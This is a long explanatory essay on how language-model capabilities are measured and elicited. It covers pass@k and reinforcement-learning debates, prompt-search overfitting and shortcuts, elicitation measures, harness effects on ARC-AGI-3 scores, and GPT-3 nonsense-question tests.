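$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

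At $k=1$, all thresholds have equal weight. At $k=128$, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.02. Pass@128 therefore mostly counts the problems that a model solves at least once or twice in a hundred tries, and solving any of them more reliably raises the score very little.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several versions of RLVR on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on harder or altered versions. The starting model solved 14.9% of the test problems at least one time in five, but only 1.1% at least four times in five. These figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0% after training with GRPO, a common form of RLVR, and to 33.6% and 23.3% with the best method. On one set of probability problems, the starting model scored well when a success rate below 1% counted as solving a problem, but its score had dropped sharply by the time the threshold reached 2.5%.

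These results show that training made the models much more reliable, which Yue and colleagues never denied. They don't show that the rare successes were guesses, because a model that writes a valid proof once in a hundred attempts fails at a threshold of 0.2, and so does a model that guesses the right number equally rarely. Cover@τ is a good measure for someone who wants to use a model, but reading the reasoning is a better way to tell whether a rare success is genuine.

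### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The crossover is no longer very controversial. Papers on both sides report that ordinary RLVR raises pass@1 and often lowers pass@k at large $k$. Much of the work in 2026 has been about why trained models can no longer solve some problems even with many samples, and whether they become able to solve others at the same time.

Part of the answer may be that the training draws too few samples. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), training with unlimited samples would multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every problem, so none would become harder. Real training might draw eight samples per problem. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, all eight will be wrong 92% of the time, which leaves the training almost nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the whole model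 and can make the rare correct solution disappear.

Zhou therefore looked at problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has a fair chance of solving within 256 tries, meaning a success rate of at least about 0.2%. With ordinary training, the model lost solutions to such problems. Zhou then changed the training to keep the model close to its base version on any problem where the base model failed all eight tries. This produced higher pass@1 and pass@256 than ordinary training. Zhou says the method preserves old solutions and does not discover new ones.

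Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that the loss comes from the way the training works, but think the loss conceals real gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 20 passes through a standard set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its average pass@1 on two harder test sets barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The extra training made the model repeat its most common solutions without helping it solve much more.

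They then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so overall pass@256 fell. When they trained only on problems where all eight samples were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder test sets.

This is the most direct evidence against the view that RLVR can only bring out what a base model already has. But a problem that a model fails 256 times is not necessarily beyond it. By the rule of three, its success rate could be as high as about 1.2%. If the true rate were 0.3%, the model would fail all 256 tries 46% of the time, and a second 256 tries would then include at least one success more often than not, without any training. Chen and colleagues analyse this sampling noise in an appendix, but "unsolvable" here still means that one model failed a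 fixed number of times, and training may have made very rare successes less rare.

Their full method concentrates training on problems that the model seldom or never gets right. It matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on three test sets, and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of three problems out of 30. Their remedy is close to the reverse of Zhou's, which shields problems from training when all eight tries fail, although both papers conclude that ordinary training loses rare solutions.

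Some researchers have looked at the models' internal activity instead. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 patterns of activity that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and took them as direct evidence that RLVR builds new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about arithmetic, finding that training changed which outputs the model produced but not how it represented reasoning errors internally. The two results are compatible if training mostly redirects existing abilities and adds a few new patterns. A new pattern also isn't necessarily a new ability, since it might only help the model use an old one more often.

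Researchers disagree on how many samples to allow. *AGPO* (2026) treats pass@k at a sufficiently large $k$ as the limit of what a model can do, while *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping $k$ between 2 and 32, because more tries give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a right answer by accident. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that a model has gained capacity if it solves problems it previously failed to solve with the same large number of samples. The number chosen therefore partly decides the result. Wang and colleagues, whose thresholds count a model as incapable if it succeeds only very rarely, side with those who think RLVR creates new capabilities.

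The evidence so far favours a modest version of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Most of what ordinary RLVR adds at pass@1 comes from raising the probability of solutions that the base model could already produce, which makes some other solutions less likely. The stronger claim, that RLVR never takes a model beyond its base version, now looks doubtful. Nearly all of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Chen and colleagues used only 7-billion-parameter models and say that their explanation still needs testing on larger ones.

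## How much searching for a prompt can add to a result

OpenAI printed every sample it had drawn when it published four GPT-3 poems in the style of Wallace Stevens, but it had tried a few prompts first. Searching for a prompt can make a result misleading in two ways. The chosen prompt may have scored best by luck on the questions used to compare prompts, or it may give the model information about the answers that the model lacked. Testing the prompt on new questions reveals luck, but a prompt that supplies information can keep working on new questions, so it needs a different check.

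### The luckiest of fifty prompts

Suppose a model answers two-option questions at random. A tester writes 50 prompts and tries each on the same 20 questions. The chance that any one prompt gets 15 or more right is only 2.1%, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

$$1-(1-0.0207)^{50}\approx 0.65.$$

On average, the best of the 50 prompts gets 14.9 answers right, or about 75%. A reader who saw only that prompt and its score would probably conclude that the model was doing better than guessing.

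The tester can check whether the gain is real by running the winning prompt on held-out items, meaning questions that played no part in choosing it. The model is still guessing, so its expected score drops back to 50%. A prompt that really helped would raise the score on these items too.

Using more questions in the search also reduces the problem. This table gives the expected score of the best prompt when the model guesses under all of them:

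| Questions | Best of 10 prompts | Best of 50 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 75% | 85% |
| 200 | 55% | 58% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 52% | 53% | 54% |

These figures assume that results under different prompts are independent. Prompts that reword one another usually lead to the same mistakes, so searching among them adds less. In any case, choosing one prompt out of 50 can add at most $\log_2 50$, or 5.6 bits, the same limit as choosing one sample out of 50.

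A short test can also fail to identify a good prompt. If one of the 50 prompts has a success rate of 80% and the model guesses under the other 49, the good prompt gets the highest score outright on a 20-question test only about 63% of the time. Otherwise, at least one lucky prompt ties or beats it.

### Choosing a prompt with five examples

By 2021, many researchers were reporting that language models could learn a task from a handful of solved examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that these researchers had often used far more labelled examples to choose the prompt. Someone with only a handful of examples might choose a much worse prompt.

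Perez and colleagues tested this on LAMA, a collection of facts covering 41 relations, such as where a person was born. The model has to supply a missing name. Each relation had up to 16 candidate prompts, 12 on average. People wrote some of them by hand, and the rest came from Wikipedia sentences or automatic paraphrases. They used nine models, from one with 82 million parameters to the largest GPT-3, and gave each model five solved examples.

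They then chose among the prompts using only those five examples. One of their methods, cross-validation, shows the model four examples, tests it on the fifth and repeats this until each example has been used as the test. For comparison, they also picked the prompt with the best score on a much larger labelled set, as earlier researchers had done.

The prompts that Perez and colleagues chose with five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, closing only 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for picking at random. For most of the smaller models, the prompt it chose beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement in the models they tested that way.

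A person with a new task and five examples therefore couldn't expect to match the published scores. But the gap of 5 to 7 points doesn't show that the best prompts scored well only by chance, because a prompt can be better and still be hard to identify.

Luck may explain part of the gap. Perez and colleagues apparently used the same questions, about 120 for each relation, both to pick the best prompt and to score it. If twelve prompts each had a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of one another, the top score would be about 7 points above the average by luck alone. Luck must have added less than that here, because the prompts shared the same questions and some clearly worked better than others.

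Searching over training settings can also inflate a method's score. ADAPET, a method for training a model on 32 examples, averaged 77.2 on eight language tasks when Perez and colleagues picked its settings with the large labelled set. When they used cross-validation instead, it averaged 73.0, slightly below the 73.9 for settings picked at random. An older method, PET, had scored 74.1, so ADAPET's lead over it depended on the extra labelled data.

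Some differences between prompts are much too large to be luck. In *Do Language Models Learn Commonsense Knowledge?*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) varied the layout of the prompt and the formula for ranking a model's answers. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the right ending for a short scene, the same 7-billion-parameter model scored from 50.8% to 70.5%. The test has 10,042 questions, so luck would account for only about a point. On WinoGrande, a set of 1,267 questions about what a word in a sentence refers to, scores ranged only from 59.7% to 62.0%, and luck could explain most of that difference.

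### A search that learns the answers

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that prompt searches have a problem that testing on held-out items can't reveal. They also used LAMA, but with BERT, a model that fills in blanks. With hand-written prompts such as "Dante was born in", followed by a blank, BERT got 31.1% of the facts right. Researchers had treated this score as the minimum share of the facts that BERT had stored, and had searched for better prompts to raise it.

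AutoPrompt, a program that swaps words in and out of a prompt to improve its results on a set of training facts, reached 42.2%. Its prompt for a person's nationality contains the words "badminton pieces internationally representing". OptiPrompt, which Zhong and colleagues developed, reached 48.6%. It adjusts the numbers that represent words inside the model, so its prompts don't have to correspond to actual words.

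A prompt can do well on the test by exploiting which answers are common in the training facts, even though the training facts and the test facts didn't overlap. For example, Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the questions about continents. A prompt that makes the model answer "Antarctica" every time will do well on places that weren't in the training facts, without using any geography the model has learned.

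Zhong and colleagues trained a simple word-counting program, which used no language model, on the training facts alone to see how many of the test facts it could predict. It got 24.6% of them right. It reached 62% on products and their manufacturers, because it only had to learn, for instance, that things with "BMW" in their names come from BMW.

Zhong and colleagues then ran the prompt searches on copies of BERT with some or all of the learned numbers replaced by random ones. A fully random copy contains no facts about the world, so any right answer must come from the search. OptiPrompt still found prompts that produced some right answers. Most, but not all, of these prompts worked by making the model give the most common answer. AutoPrompt got no right answers from the fully random copy, but it got some when only the numbers that represent words were random.

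AutoPrompt used the same shortcut with the real BERT. For six relations, its prompts produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for the position a person held produced "bishop" for everyone in the test.

Zhong and colleagues used these controls to divide the test facts into easy and hard. They counted a fact as easy if either the word-counting program or a randomised copy of BERT trained on the training facts could predict it, and as hard otherwise.

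| Prompts | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the hand-written prompts on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. Most of the knowledge it appeared to find in BERT may therefore have come from the training facts. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on hard facts, which is much better evidence that BERT had stored facts the hand-written prompts missed.

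The division between easy and hard facts isn't perfect, because BERT may also have stored many of the easy facts, and some hard facts may follow patterns that the controls missed. Searching for prompts also made some answers worse. When asked which continent Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, is in, BERT answered "Wales" with the hand-written prompt and "Antarctica" with both AutoPrompt's and OptiPrompt's prompts.

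A survey of this research, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), mentions a more favourable explanation for some of the gains. A prompt may work better because it resembles the text the model learned from. That would be elicitation, since the wording would help the model retrieve what it had already stored.

### Controls for hints, worked examples and corrections

People who use a commercial model usually can't randomise its weights (the numbers it learned in training), but they can run the same kind of control, which keeps the help a person gave and removes either the model's ability or the question. If the answers are still right, the help was enough to produce them.

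The simplest control is to leave out the question. Li and colleagues did this with their commonsense tests by giving the model only the possible answers and checking which it ranked highest. On HellaSwag, where guessing gets 25%, the model beat guessing by more than 26 points without being given the scene it was supposed to complete. On PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physical tasks, it beat guessing by more than 21 points. On WinoGrande it did little better than guessing, so success on that test depended much more on the question. Anyone who adds a hint can check it the same way, by giving the model only the hint and the options.

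Some hints help only in combination with the question. For example, the formula needed for a physics problem doesn't give the answer by itself. To judge how much such a hint helps, a tester can give the same question and hint to a weaker model. If the weaker model also succeeds, the hint has probably removed most of the difficulty. If it fails, the stronger model supplied something that the hint did not. The tester can then fairly claim that the stronger model can solve such problems when told the formula, but not that it can choose the formula itself.

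*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes training three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Instruct model on worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek R1. As few as 29 solutions were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version, but the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions improved only slightly or got worse. The solutions alone therefore don't explain the larger model's improvement. It may already have been able to reason, or it may have been better at learning a new skill from a few examples.

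A user's corrections are easy to overlook because they come after the model has answered. On a two-option question, telling the model it is wrong reveals the right answer. With four options, even a model that is only guessing will reach the right answer by elimination within four tries if the user keeps rejecting the wrong ones.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on two-option questions and always switches its answer when a user asks whether it is sure. If the user asks only after wrong answers, the model scores 100%. If the user asks after every answer, it scores 40%. Challenging right and wrong answers alike therefore shows whether the model can find its own mistakes or whether the improvement comes from the user knowing the answers.

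Some corrections don't supply knowledge of this kind. A programmer who pastes an error message back into a conversation gives the model information that any user would have, even one who doesn't know how to fix the program.

### How little input is enough

If a small addition to a model produces a large improvement, the model probably contributed most of what the task required. Several recent papers try to measure the size of the addition.

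*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counts how many of a model's parameters have to change to elicit a capability. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and one with every parameter trainable. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At a typical 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, the size of about 200 characters of plain text. This count leaves out the examples and computing used to find the right values.

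Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure prompts, training examples and changes to parameters in the same unit. They consider programs that can use a model's weights and add whatever else they need to do a task. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $T$ for the task and $\delta$ for the required score. The complexity of the task given the model is

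$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}(P_\theta)\ge\delta\},$$

which is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score. If the shortest program is very long without the model and short with it, the model already contains most of the information that the task requires.

They estimated this for three open models. With an empty prompt, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as large. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. Reynolds and McDonell had improved GPT-3's translations from French by a similar amount just by rewording the prompt.

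Vergara-Browne and colleagues kept the best results from many settings, which can inflate a score, but luck can't explain a rise of more than 40 points in mathematics. They also repeated their search on models with random weights. Their best score on GSM8K was 1.1% with a random version of Olmo3-7B, compared with 67.6% with the trained version. On a test of following instructions, the random version scored 26.6% and the trained one 68.5%. About a quarter of the instruction test therefore required nothing that the model had learned from text, perhaps because a fixed pattern of output can satisfy some simple instructions.

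A program's length also limits how much luck a search can add to a result. Only $2^b$ programs are exactly $b$ bits long, so choosing among all of them can add at most $b$ bits. This limit holds even if nobody recorded the number of attempts, but it is rarely strict enough to replace held-out items. Guessing the right answers to 20 two-option questions takes only 20 bits of luck, and even a short English sentence can contain more than that.

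No general method can calculate the shortest program, so researchers can report only the shortest one they have found. They can show that a small addition is enough, but not that a large one is necessary, because a prompt that nobody has tried may work just as well as a megabyte of extra training.

The same experiments give some evidence on how much current models still depend on prompts. Before developers train a model to follow instructions and answer questions, a few solved examples can make an enormous difference, as they did for Olmo3-32B. After that training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little improvement in the smaller models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested. Developers now do in advance much of the work that GPT-3's users did by searching for prompts.

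Wording can still matter. The further training included practice material for both GSM8K and the instruction test, so these models may depend more on the prompt for unfamiliar tasks. Two prompts of the same length can also get very different results. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, for instance, changing a single word could still affect accuracy.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record its surprise at the right answer, in bits. An answer to which the model gave a probability of one half counts as 1 bit, and one to which it gave a quarter counts as 2. They then subtract the average surprise that remains on new examples after training:

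$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-L_{\text{final}}).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the surprise at example $i$, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the average surprise on new examples at the end. EDL stands for excess description length.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's surprise eventually averages 0.5 bits per example. If it is 5 bits at the first example, 1 bit at the second and 0.5 from then on, the total surprise above that average is 5 bits. If it falls steadily from 5 bits to 0.5 over a thousand examples, the total is about 2,250 bits. The rapid fall suggests that the examples elicited an ability, while the slow one suggests that they taught it.

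One example can be enough because it may only need to show the model which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several reasonable answers, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A single solved example shows which kind of answer the tester wants without teaching the model any arithmetic.

The measure has a built-in check against memorisation. If the training answers are random, a model may memorise them all, but it won't get better at predicting new ones, so the expected EDL is zero. Learning a format can still distort the result. A model that quickly learns to begin with "The answer is" predicts the text better without getting better at the task, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only how well it predicts the answer itself.

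Their paper is theoretical and uses simplified examples. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to real language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform about as well, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked this difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Without them, the argument would be circular, because the only evidence that the model already had the ability would be that it needed little training to show it.

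These measures don't remove the need for controls, because a small addition can contain a very effective shortcut. Naming one of the seven continents takes less than 3 bits, and always answering "Antarctica" gets 72% of LAMA's continent questions right. There is also no agreed number of bits at which elicitation ends and teaching begins. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set one and instead report how the score rises as the program gets longer.

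### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When a model works through a long task, the software around it, called the harness, determines what new text the model receives at each step. The harness can affect results as much as the wording of a prompt did for GPT-3.

The clearest recent example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar game-like environments behave. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same set of environments. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

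With the Standard harness, the model carries only its saved notes from one step to the next and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter also preserves that reasoning, and it condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the context window.

The difference is unlikely to be luck. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points higher than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort.

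The other possibility is that the harness contained information about the puzzles. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had already addressed this in July, after a dispute over an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that OpenAI had not developed for the test and that any user of its API could turn on.

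GPT-5.6 Sol also serves as a control. It scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI then ran it with a setup that kept its reasoning and condensed its conversations, and reported 38.3%.

| Model | Standard or official harness | Reasoning retained, conversations condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (ARC Prize's test) |

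If these settings alone had solved the puzzles, Sol should also have scored close to 100%, so Astra itself must have contributed a great deal to its 99.9%. The comparison is only approximate, because different organisations ran the two tests. The two figures for Sol may also differ in more than the settings, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the improvement as a tripling, whereas going from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly a fivefold increase.

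OpenAI used the 99.9% figure when it launched Astra, and many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. Comparing them directly makes the whole 92-point difference look like an improvement in the model. With the standard harness for both models, the difference is 55 points, which is still very large.

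The 99.9% supports the claim that Astra can solve nearly all of these environments when its harness preserves its earlier reasoning. It is the better measure of the most that Astra can do, as Harding and Sharadin's account of capability would imply. The 62.7% is better for comparing different companies' models under the same conditions, with each model relying on its own notes.

Neither score shows how well Astra would do outside this test. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was much more impressed by Astra than he had been by GPT-3, and welcomed the evidence that it builds explicit models of the environments it explores. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and that nobody yet knew the answer. He expected the model to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks.

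## When a claim of hidden ability can be refuted

When a search for a prompt fails, a defender of the model can say, like the believer in Popper's spell, that nobody has found the right one yet. But people who claim a model has a hidden ability usually have in mind some limit on how hard it should be to find. If they state that limit beforehand, others can test the claim.

### Fixing the prompt or the budget

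The simplest way to limit a claim is to tie it to a single prompt. Suppose someone claims that, with a published prompt and settings, GPT-3 correctly sorts at least 90% of questions into sense and nonsense. Anyone with access to GPT-3 can test this on a hundred new questions. If GPT-3 sorts only 60 of them correctly, the claim is false, even if another prompt might have done better.

Someone who claims that a model has a hidden ability, but hasn't found a prompt that shows it, can make the claim refutable by limiting the search for one. They might claim, for example, that an experienced user with forty practice items will find a prompt that sorts 90% of held-out items correctly within fifty tries. Prompts that contain the answers shouldn't count. If the user's best prompt gets 60%, the claim has failed for that user, and a few more failures by other users would refute it for experienced users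 in general. The person who made the claim can ask for another fifty tries, but they would then be making a new and weaker claim.

### How much a failed search proves

A failed search also makes it less likely that any working prompt exists. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that there is a working prompt, and let $d$ be the probability that the search would have found one if there were. The search can fail because no working prompt exists, which has probability $1-p$, or because one exists and the search missed it, which has probability $p(1-d)$. The probability that a working prompt exists after the search has failed is therefore

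$$\frac{p(1-d)}{(1-p)+p(1-d)}=\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that a model has a hidden ability, a thorough search that finds nothing lowers it to 0.09, assuming the search had a 0.9 chance of finding the ability if it existed ($d=0.9$). A cursory search with $d=0.2$ lowers it only to 0.44.

| Probability before the search | After failure, d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
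|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

A model's failure on one wording of a task doesn't refute the claim that it has a hidden ability. Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 most of their stories in only one wording, and complained that their lack of access had limited them to comparatively few examples. A reader could accept every failure they reported and still reasonably expect a better prompt to work.

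A failed search multiplies the odds that a working prompt exists by $1-d$, whatever they were before. An admirer and a sceptic who disagree about $p$ can therefore agree on $d$ before the search starts, and both will know how far a failure should move them. Ten independent failed searches with $d=0.2$ multiply the odds by $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, nearly the same effect as one failed search with $d=0.9$. But if ten people try the same obvious wordings, the later searches add very little evidence.

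$d$ is hard to estimate. One way is to run the same kind of search for abilities the model is known to have. If users with the same budget find working prompts for 18 out of 20 of these, $d$ is about 0.9. This estimate is probably too high for a hidden ability, since we know about the other abilities only because somebody has already found prompts for them.

Gwern usually found a working prompt in the end, so he should accept a fairly high $d$. A hard search of his that failed should then count heavily against the model. He also had something like a stopping rule. He considered that language models might be unable to do a task only after ruling out the four causes he blamed for most of GPT-3's errors: a text window that was too short, a bad prompt, the way GPT-3 splits text into tokens, and noisy sampling.

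He reported at least one clear failure, on parity, the problem of deciding whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. However many solved examples he added, GPT-3 gave the two answers almost exactly equal probabilities. His view was therefore easier to refute than his remark that the question is "whether any prompt works" suggests.

Running one prompt many times tests only that prompt. If it produces no right answers in $n$ draws, the rule of three puts its success rate at those settings below about $3/n$, but another prompt could succeed every time. Trying 300 different prompts once each isn't decisive either. If one prompt in a thousand always works, there is a 74% chance that 300 prompts picked at random will include none of the working ones. That search has a $d$ of only 0.26, so its failure would lower a 0.5 probability that the model has the ability to 0.43.

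### The nonsense questions

One dispute about GPT-3 lasted long enough for both sides to settle on specific prompts and test them. It began in July 2020 with Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, in which GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood the questions, it answered yes. He warned that other prompts could change GPT-3's behaviour drastically, and linked to one by Nick Cammarata.

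Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, had told GPT-3 that the text was a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and had added two examples of nonsense questions. He told Arram Sabeti that he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tested the idea on 51 questions at temperature 0. Sabeti's prompt had thirteen solved examples, five of them nonsense questions.

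| Kind of question | Correctly identified as sense or nonsense |
|---|---|
| Common factual questions | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated questions | 8 of 10 |
| Sensible questions about physically impossible things | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible questions that nobody could answer | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | 14 of 15 |

GPT-3 flagged all the nonsense questions except one, which asked for the volume of a square. So anyone who had concluded from Lacker's results that GPT-3 could not flag nonsense was wrong.

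The score for common questions is slightly too high. GPT-3 first called "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, asked again and counted the new answer as correct. Because the question had led him to change the examples, it was no longer a held-out item. Leaving it out changes the total for sensible questions only slightly, from 29 out of 36 to 28 out of 35.

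A more serious problem appeared when Sabeti turned his nonsense examples into eight similar questions that made sense. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to six of them, including "How do you spackle a wall?" and "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" It had partly learned to reject questions that used words from the examples. Sabeti left these eight out of his totals, along with five sensible questions that he ran as checks, all of which GPT-3 accepted. Including all thirteen lowers the score for sensible questions from 81% to 73%. But he wrote the eight to resemble nonsense, so neither figure predicts how GPT-3 would do on ordinary questions.

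GPT-3 also flagged five of the ten unanswerable questions, such as what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. Sabeti suggested that someone find out whether GPT-3 could learn the difference between ignorance and nonsense.

### Hofstadter and rictic

Two years later the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published nine similar exchanges in The Economist, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022). He and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3, for instance, when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Hofstadter called it "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He argued that most people don't notice this because they ask easy questions whose answers are already in published text. He didn't say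 how many questions he and Bender had tried or whether a prompt came before them.

A LessWrong user called rictic replied with a prompt that told GPT-3 to answer questions about real events and say "yo be real" to nonsense. With this prompt, GPT-3 separated Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense from sensible questions well enough for rictic to call it reliable. rictic used OpenAI's default settings, flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be sensible or nonsense, and published a single attempt in full. This rules out choosing among samples, though one session with a few questions is a small test. rictic also pointed out that one of the nine questions, about the record for walking across the English Channel, wasn't quite nonsense, because a Sudanese refugee had walked nearly all the way through the Channel Tunnel in 2015.

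Another LessWrong user objected that the prompt made the task much easier by stating that some questions would be nonsense. People rarely ask nonsense questions, so without that statement a model should start with a very low probability that a question is nonsense. The user guessed that the statement might raise this probability from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3. Reaching 80% from 1 in 10,000 takes about 15 bits of evidence from the question, while reaching it from 1 in 3 takes only 3. A crude clue, such as the fact that "Obama" and "prime number" rarely appear together, might supply those 3 bits.

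rictic showed that GPT-3 could identify such questions after a warning, and Hofstadter showed that it didn't do so without one. Hofstadter also made the stronger claim that GPT-3 has no concepts at all. rictic's results are some evidence against that claim, but weaker evidence than they seem if crude clues were enough to identify the questions.

Tests by Ernest Davis suggest that the form of the question mattered too. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), he told GPT-3 in several wordings that Sally's cow had died and asked when it would be alive again. One answer was nine months, and another involved resurrection on Judgment Day. But when he asked whether the cow would ever be alive again, GPT-3 replied that it never would. A question that begins with "when" assumes that the event will happen, and GPT-3 tended to accept that assumption even when it could reject the same idea if asked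 neutrally. Most of Hofstadter's questions contain this kind of assumption. Davis described his collection of tests as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and each wording has one published answer, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Davis's prediction

Davis had a different explanation for rictic's result. He suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and predicted that it would also reply "yo be real" to questions that were unusual but meaningful. Asking such questions is a good test because nobody had yet tried them and the two explanations lead to different predictions about the replies.

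Davis (2022) published the results on 19 June 2022. He had changed rictic's prompt before running the test, because people also say things like "yo be real" to a question that nobody could be expected to answer. His version gave an example of each of three allowed replies: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He published all 25 questions that he ran with this prompt.

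| GPT-3's reply | Number of questions | How good the replies were |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | 7 | 5 right, 2 wrong |
| "I don't know" | 14 | Several of the questions were easy |
| "Yo be real" | 4 | 3 of the questions were meaningful |

GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to some meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. The fourth "yo be real" was in response to a question about the prophet Amos's pet lobster. GPT-3 said it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It correctly said that Buffalo would see a solar eclipse on 8 April 2024, then wrongly said the same about 7 April.

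Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to distinguish the three categories better than chance but was "certainly not reliable", and he noted that the sample was very small. He had predicted that GPT-3 would sometimes reject meaningful questions, and it did so three times. But if it had simply been rejecting anything unusual, it should have rejected many more. For example, when he asked the unusual question of whether Lady Gaga's lawyer owns a Schnauzer, it answered "I don't know", which is the right answer for anyone who doesn't know the lawyer.

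Because Davis changed the prompt, these results show only that his own version didn't make GPT-3 reliable. rictic's claim was about a different prompt, with two possible replies. Davis also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact wording. He reported that GPT-3 still said "yo be real" to the questions it had rejected before, and gave wrong answers where it had previously said "I don't know". This tests rictic's prompt directly, but Davis published only a summary, so readers can't count the cases or check his verdicts. Neither test shows that GPT-3 would fail with every prompt.

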